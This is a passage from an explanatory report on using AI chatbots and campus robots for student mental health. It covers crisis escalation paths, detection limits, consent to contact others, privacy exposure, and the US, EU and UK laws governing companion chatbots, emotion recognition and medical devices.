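Campus counselling mostly happens in office hours, but some students find a chatbot most useful in the middle of the night. A university that offers one around the clock needs people available to respond at hours when it may not have needed them before. If its own staff can't do this, it needs a contract with an outside crisis service whose staff know how to reach campus security and the counsellor on call.

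During vacations, campus security can't check on a student who is at her parents' house 500 miles away, and a counsellor's licence may not cover the state or country she is in. The tool should ask "Where are you right now?" as soon as it detects danger, because her enrolment address or her phone's country code may not match her location, particularly if she is an international student or spending a year abroad.

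A detector that works well in one language may miss a student in danger who writes in another. Nearly all the research that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed was in English. A student who normally writes to a chatbot in English may switch to her first language when she is desperate. Universities should ask suppliers for error rates in the languages their students speak.

### What a robot hears

A talking robot has to turn speech into text before any detector can process it. If the speech recognition software transcribes "I want to die" as "I want to dye", a keyword rule will miss it, and the opposite mistake could raise an alarm when a student talks about dyeing her hair. Students' accents caused so much trouble in the Blossom trial that everyone had to type, so these mistakes may mostly affect international students.

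When a student seems to say something alarming, the robot can repeat it and ask whether it heard correctly. This is sensible if she is alone but could be humiliating if her roommate is listening. Before repeating anything, the robot should offer to continue the conversation on her phone.

A robot in a shared room may also pick up a roommate, a visitor or a television drama without distinguishing them from the student who signed up for it, and the alert will carry that student's name. The reviewer who calls her should begin by asking how she is and who was in the room, without repeating what the robot heard, because the person who needs help may be her roommate.

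Robots also break down. Slow dormitory Wi-Fi at MIT caused problems for Jibo, and a robot that relies on an online detector can't raise an alarm when it is offline. A card with emergency numbers on the robot's base would give students a backup and cost almost nothing. In a laboratory, an experimenter who leaves the room to give a student privacy should receive the alert directly and stay close enough to return within a minute.

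### Consent to contact others, and fear of what happens next

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for getting consent in advance. An adult user names one other adult, who must accept the role within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, with a target of under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason but no details of the chat.

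A university could copy most of this feature. The student chooses the contact, is told before anyone else, and keeps her words private. But the feature helps only those who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, and reports that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult. A university can solve this by including the choice of contact in its sign-up form.

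The person a student has chosen as a contact may be the wrong one to call. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 40% of the crises began with a conflict or loss in a relationship. One respondent's only support was her boyfriend, and he was the problem. Students should be able to name more than one contact and change them at any time. When there is time, staff should ask the student which one to call.

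Fear of the consequences may keep a student from saying anything. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of hospital, stigma and, for younger people, fear that their parents will find out. A university student may also worry that staff will make her take a leave of absence. The Jed Foundation, an American charity for student mental health, has long advised universities to write down in advance how they will respond to suicidal students and when they will notify an emergency contact.

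The tool should show students the main points of that policy before they start: whether anyone reads their conversations, what would lead staff to act and whom staff might tell. Some students will hold back after reading this, but otherwise they would find out when a stranger phones about something they thought was private.

### A minimum escalation path

No study has tested whether a complete path of this kind prevents suicide among students who use a chatbot or robot. Some of the steps have evidence behind them, and the rest come from ordinary clinical caution. (Some laws also require a crisis protocol.)

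| Step | Minimum | Who is responsible | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Ask about suicidal thoughts, phone anyone who reports them, and record a location, phone number and chosen contacts | Research team or counselling service | Judgement. Trials do some of this but haven't tested whether it prevents harm |
| Detection | Use two independent checks, at least one of which takes in the whole conversation | Supplier, with the university checking a random sample | Evidence from Stamatis and colleagues, mostly the maker's own staff |
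| Reply | Follow a protocol written by clinicians, keep the conversation open and give a working local number | Supplier | Evidence from Goel and colleagues that this makes replies safer. The effect on students is unknown |
| Human review | Have a trained person read every alert within an hour, day and night | Counselling service or outside crisis service | Judgement. One hour is OpenAI's aim, and nobody has tested it as a limit |
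| Handover | Connect the student to a counsellor directly, and call emergency services if her life is in immediate danger | The reviewer, until a named person takes over | Weak evidence that a number alone is not enough. Direct connection from a chatbot is untested |
| Later check | Contact the student the next day and again within a week | A named counsellor | Continued contact is recommended practice. The timing is judgement |

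Before opening the service, the university should have a staff member pose as a student and test the whole process, from the student's message to a person's call. The best test would use an indirect message and a location abroad, at night during the winter vacation. The main result to record is how many minutes pass before a person calls.

A university that can't provide human review can still offer breathing exercises or help with planning a week's work. It should tell students clearly that nobody is monitoring the conversations, and put a button that calls a crisis line on every screen.

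## Privacy and the law on campus

Before a counsellor can respond to an alert, someone has to read what the student told the AI companion or robot. Records that help in a crisis can also expose what she said when she was not in one, such as a complaint about her supervisor or a mention that she is gay.

### What a talking robot collects

The Cambridge robot relied on Google, OpenAI and Amazon to hold a conversation. Amazon received only the robot's replies, which it turned into speech, but a reply such as "It sounds as if the break-up with Daniel is still painful" reveals much of what the student said.

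Other robots use other suppliers, but the data are usually similar:

| Data | Companies that may process it | People at the university who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording | Speech recognition service | Researchers, IT staff |
| Video of the face | Facial analysis service, unless the program runs on the university's own computer | Researchers, IT staff |
| Transcript | Language model company, hosting company | Researchers, counsellors who review alerts |
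| Mood scores | Survey company | Researchers, well-being staff |
| Times of sessions | Robot maker, hosting company | IT staff, hall staff who manage the room |

Removing names does little to anonymise a transcript. If "student 14" talks about being the only woman in the robotics society, anyone in her department could work out who she is. Even session times can be revealing if they show that someone talks to the robot at 3 a.m. every night.

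A university can reduce these risks by running speech recognition and an open-weight language model on its own servers and deleting recordings once it has transcripts. It would then have to test the model's safety itself. Relying on a supplier's promise to delete data is less secure. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

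### Why telling a robot differs from telling a counsellor

Counsellors have a professional duty to keep what students say confidential, with exceptions such as a threat to someone's life, and can lose their licence if they breach it. In American federal courts, a legal privilege also protects conversations with a licensed psychotherapist. A robot has no professional duty of confidentiality, so the privacy of what students tell it depends on the university's policies and contracts, and a court may not extend the privilege to a machine.

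Suppose a student tells the robot that another student sexually assaulted her. A counsellor could usually keep this private while she decided what to do. Many American universities require most other employees to report sexual assault to a designated office, so a technician who came across the transcript might have to report it before she had decided whether she wanted that.

A quiet room, a couch and gentle questions all suggest counselling, so students may miss this difference and talk as freely as they would to a counsellor. A privacy notice should therefore answer students' likely questions, such as whether their tutor, their parents or a disciplinary panel could ever read the transcript.

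### Health and student records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) normally covers transcripts from a university-owned robot, because it applies to records about a student that a university keeps, or that a company keeps on its behalf. HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, usually won't protect what a student tells a campus robot. It applies to insurers, most health care providers and the companies that work for them, but excludes student records covered by FERPA.

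FERPA requires universities to get a student's consent before most disclosures of their records, but it has broad exceptions. Officials can see a record if they have a "legitimate educational interest" in it, under criteria that the university sets. The university may also share records with a student's parents if the student is their dependant for tax purposes, or with people who can help in an emergency.

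Counselling notes have more protection. FERPA has a separate category for treatment records, which a health professional makes and uses only to treat the student. The robot's transcripts might qualify if a campus psychologist used them in therapy, but almost certainly wouldn't if the well-being office put the same robot in the library. Even treatment records aren't completely safe. The University of Oregon obtained a student's counselling records without her consent while preparing for a lawsuit over its handling of her sexual assault report.

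Neither law normally covers a companion app that a student downloads herself. She has to rely on the company's privacy policy, consumer protection law and, in some states, a health data law. Participants in research funded by the US National Institutes of Health also have a certificate that bars researchers from handing over identifiable data in most legal proceedings. Students in a trial may therefore have more protection than students who later use the same robot as a campus service.

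### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both universities and app companies, and Britain has kept nearly the same rules. A PHQ-9 score or a transcript about depression counts as health data, which an organisation may process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. Students must be free to refuse consent, so a university shouldn't make talking to a robot a condition of seeing a counsellor.

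The university also needs a contract with each company that processes data for it and a legal basis for sending data outside Europe. Because the project is so sensitive, the university will probably have to carry out a formal risk assessment before the project starts. Students can ask for copies of their conversation transcripts and, in many cases, have the originals deleted. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July.

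### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems in workplaces and educational institutions that infer people's emotions from biometric data, meaning data about their body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives two main reasons for the ban: the technology is unreliable, and students and employees are in a weak position to object to it.

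According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as covering every type and level of education. It says they also treat attitudes as emotions, so that organisations can't avoid the ban by relabelling one as the other. The law firm Freshfields points out that the prohibitions apply to organisations that use a system, such as universities, as well as to those that supply it.

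The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, because text isn't biometric data. A program that inferred stress from how a student typed would probably be covered, since typing rhythm is behavioural biometric data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists other examples outside the ban, including emotion detection in an online language course and systems that detect fatigue. The ban probably doesn't cover a student's own companion app either, but it might if her university required her to use it. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering distance learning.

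There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses only if the product is a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. It doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception is limited to protecting life and health, and the organisation must show an explicit need. A university would struggle to show that it needed to scan faces for suicide risk when it could check students' messages instead.

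The AI Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This may cover a laboratory experiment but wouldn't cover a permanent campus service. The Act doesn't apply in Britain, so the Cambridge researchers could film students' faces without having to consider the ban.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this ban in place. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December. The amendment also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which include most emotion recognition that the Act still allows. These rules will now apply to most such systems from December 2027.

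### Three robots under the ban

A robot that reads faces would almost certainly be illegal as a well-being service at a university in the EU. The full version of VITA is an example, since it receives a higher reward when the person looks happier. The law allows software to detect a smile but not to infer from it that a student is happy. One version of the robot in the current USC trial adapts to how students look and sound, so it would face the same problem. Sensors that infer stress from skin conductance probably would too.

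A robot that scores only transcripts should be legal under the ban, even though the text began as speech. The law is less clear for newer voice models that process sound directly and may respond to a trembling voice without being instructed to. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is uncertain whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. The safest design converts speech to text in a separate step and passes only the text to the language model.

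The GDPR still applies to systems that fall outside the AI Act's ban. In 2022, before the Act became law, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop.

A robot that asks students to rate their own mood doesn't infer it, so the ban doesn't apply. The ratings are still sensitive data, and students should be able to skip them. Facial analysis is a poor guide to what someone feels, so a university that has to replace it with a short questionnaire loses little. But using the GAD-7 or PHQ-9 for this can make the robot more likely to count as a medical device, at least in Britain.

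### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated what chatbots may do and claim to be. Legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

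All 12 laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. These duties generally protect adults as well as children. In most cases, a provider can meet the crisis requirement by displaying a helpline, without having a person check on the student. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

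California's law, SB 243, also requires companies to publish their crisis protocol. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could well describe a robot that a student talks to every week.

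New York's definition is narrower, covering only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask about feelings without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The first Blossom robot kept no record of earlier sessions, so it probably wouldn't have qualified. Kai probably would, because it draws on past conversations and asks students how their day went. New York requires a reminder, at least every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human.

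The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover bots that simulate human conversation through text, audio or video. Neither a physical body nor a lack of memory between sessions exempts a talking robot from these laws. All the laws except Hawaii's have exceptions for business or other narrow uses, but a university shouldn't assume that emotional support qualifies. It is also unclear whether the university, the robot's maker or both would count as the provider, so their contract should state who is responsible for each duty.

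The most recent laws mainly protect children. In September, California Governor Newsom signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York followed in October with a ban on 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027.

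Some first-year students are 17, so universities can't ignore rules about minors. In Connecticut, for example, Tobey and colleagues note that providers may not offer minors a companion bot that could foreseeably offer mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A campus there may have to limit its robot to students 18 and over.

### American laws on AI therapy

At least eight states also have laws specifically on AI and mental health care. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed theirs in 2025, and Tobey and colleagues say Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. The three earlier laws protect adults but take quite different approaches.

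Illinois has the strictest law. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, though they may use it for administration and some supporting work. The law exempts self-help material that is publicly available and doesn't claim to be therapy.

Nevada bans companies from offering AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, or from claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also restricts advertising in them and prohibits companies from selling users' identifiable health information or messages.

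| Law | Covers adults? | Would it cover a campus robot? |
|---|---|---|
| California, companion chatbots | Yes | Probably, if students return to it and form a relationship with it |
| New York, companion chatbots | Yes | Probably, if it remembers students and asks about their feelings unprompted |
| New York, unsafe features | No | Possibly, if students under 18 use it |
| Illinois, AI therapy | Yes | Yes, if it provides therapy |
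| Nevada, AI therapy | Yes | Yes, if its maker designs or advertises it as mental health care |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Yes | Probably, if it uses generative AI and people would expect it to treat or help manage a condition |

How developers describe a tool can therefore matter as much as the exercises it offers. The Blossom researchers told GPT-3.5 in its prompt that it was a therapist. An Illinois university that offered such a robot to students would take a serious legal risk. Shah and colleagues' non-clinical coach would be legally safer there.

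Under Illinois's approach, a university's well-being office may be able to offer an unsupervised stress-management chatbot, while a psychologist at the counselling centre may not assign a client a chatbot that provides CBT, even though the psychologist is better placed to notice if the chatbot is making the student worse.

### When a tool becomes a medical device

In the United States, a tool is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't intend to regulate low-risk wellness products as devices, according to its January 2026 guidance, *General Wellness*. The maker of such a product may claim that it promotes relaxation or helps manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

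Under the FDA's wellness policy, a robot that "helps students relax before exams" could be a wellness product, but the same robot with the same script would be a medical device if its maker said it treated anxiety disorders. A wellness product must also be low-risk. The guidance gives lasers, implants and electrical stimulation as examples of risky technology, but these examples don't show how the FDA would judge an LLM that talks to distressed students.

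Even when software counts as a medical device, the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers, gives the example of an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". For devices that need review, the briefing describes trials with a sham or active comparison, because placebo effects are strong in mental health research. Few of the student trials would meet that standard.

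The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by November 2025, none for mental health. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, an article on an app company's website, Moen (2026) found 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September 2026, but still no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Universities therefore cannot buy an FDA-authorised therapy chatbot that uses generative AI.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper suggests basing risk on how independently a device acts and how serious its clinical role is, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Under this approach, a robot that treated depression without supervision would face stricter requirements than one that reminded students to do breathing exercises. The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely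 based on how doctors train. But the FDA page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies a more explicit test. Under its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, updated in July 2026, software is likely to be a medical device if it has both a medical purpose and "high functionality". AI coaches, companions and therapists count as high functionality because they generate personalised replies, while fixed exercises on a digital worksheet do not. A chatbot that delivers a CBT exercise could therefore be a medical device while a worksheet with the same exercise is unregulated, even though the worksheet group improved most in the Blossom trial.

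The MHRA may infer a medical purpose that isn't stated on a tool's label if the tool includes the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 and people can keep using it whatever they score. It may do the same if clinicians regularly recommend a "well-being" app to people with moderate depression. A university counselling service could therefore affect a product's legal status through how it refers students to it.

A robot and its software may form a single medical device or a system if the software works only with that robot and the maker sells them together for a medical purpose. Makers of devices in Britain's lowest risk class certify their own products and register them with the MHRA, while higher classes need outside approval. A university should therefore ask for trial results even when a supplier says its chatbot is a registered medical device.

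### Would stricter rules help students?

The case for stricter rules is strongest for students at high risk. In November 2025, the FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression, according to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*. They hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, and were also concerned about selling such a treatment over the counter. Students can't easily check a supplier's safety claims, and they may assume that a robot in a university building has passed a medical review.

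The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), however, that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its members include device makers and AI developers, who would save money under lighter rules. The concern is still reasonable, because counselling centres reach only a minority of students, and a student who can't use a supervised chatbot may turn to an unsupervised one.

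Medical device rules depend on a product's purpose, so they fall most heavily on companies that say openly that they want to treat depression. A companion app that promises only friendship may avoid them, even if depressed students use it every night. The rules also give makers of well-being tools a reason to turn away students with high PHQ-9 scores, because excluding them makes a medical purpose harder to infer, but this leaves out the students who may need help most.

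Limits on selling students' messages, a tested crisis protocol and a ban on analyzing their faces would protect students while still allowing CBT exercises and supportive conversation. A complete ban on therapeutic conversations with AI would take much more away from students, because it would also rule out the supervised services that would be easiest to study and correct.

Britain plans to test such tools under supervision. The MHRA (2026) announced in June that it and NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, had received £2 million to continue their work on digital mental health until autumn 2028. They plan an "AI airlock" in which companies can test ways of managing AI risks with the regulator. This could provide evidence on which safeguards work before Britain makes them compulsory, although students will keep using ordinary chatbots in the meantime.
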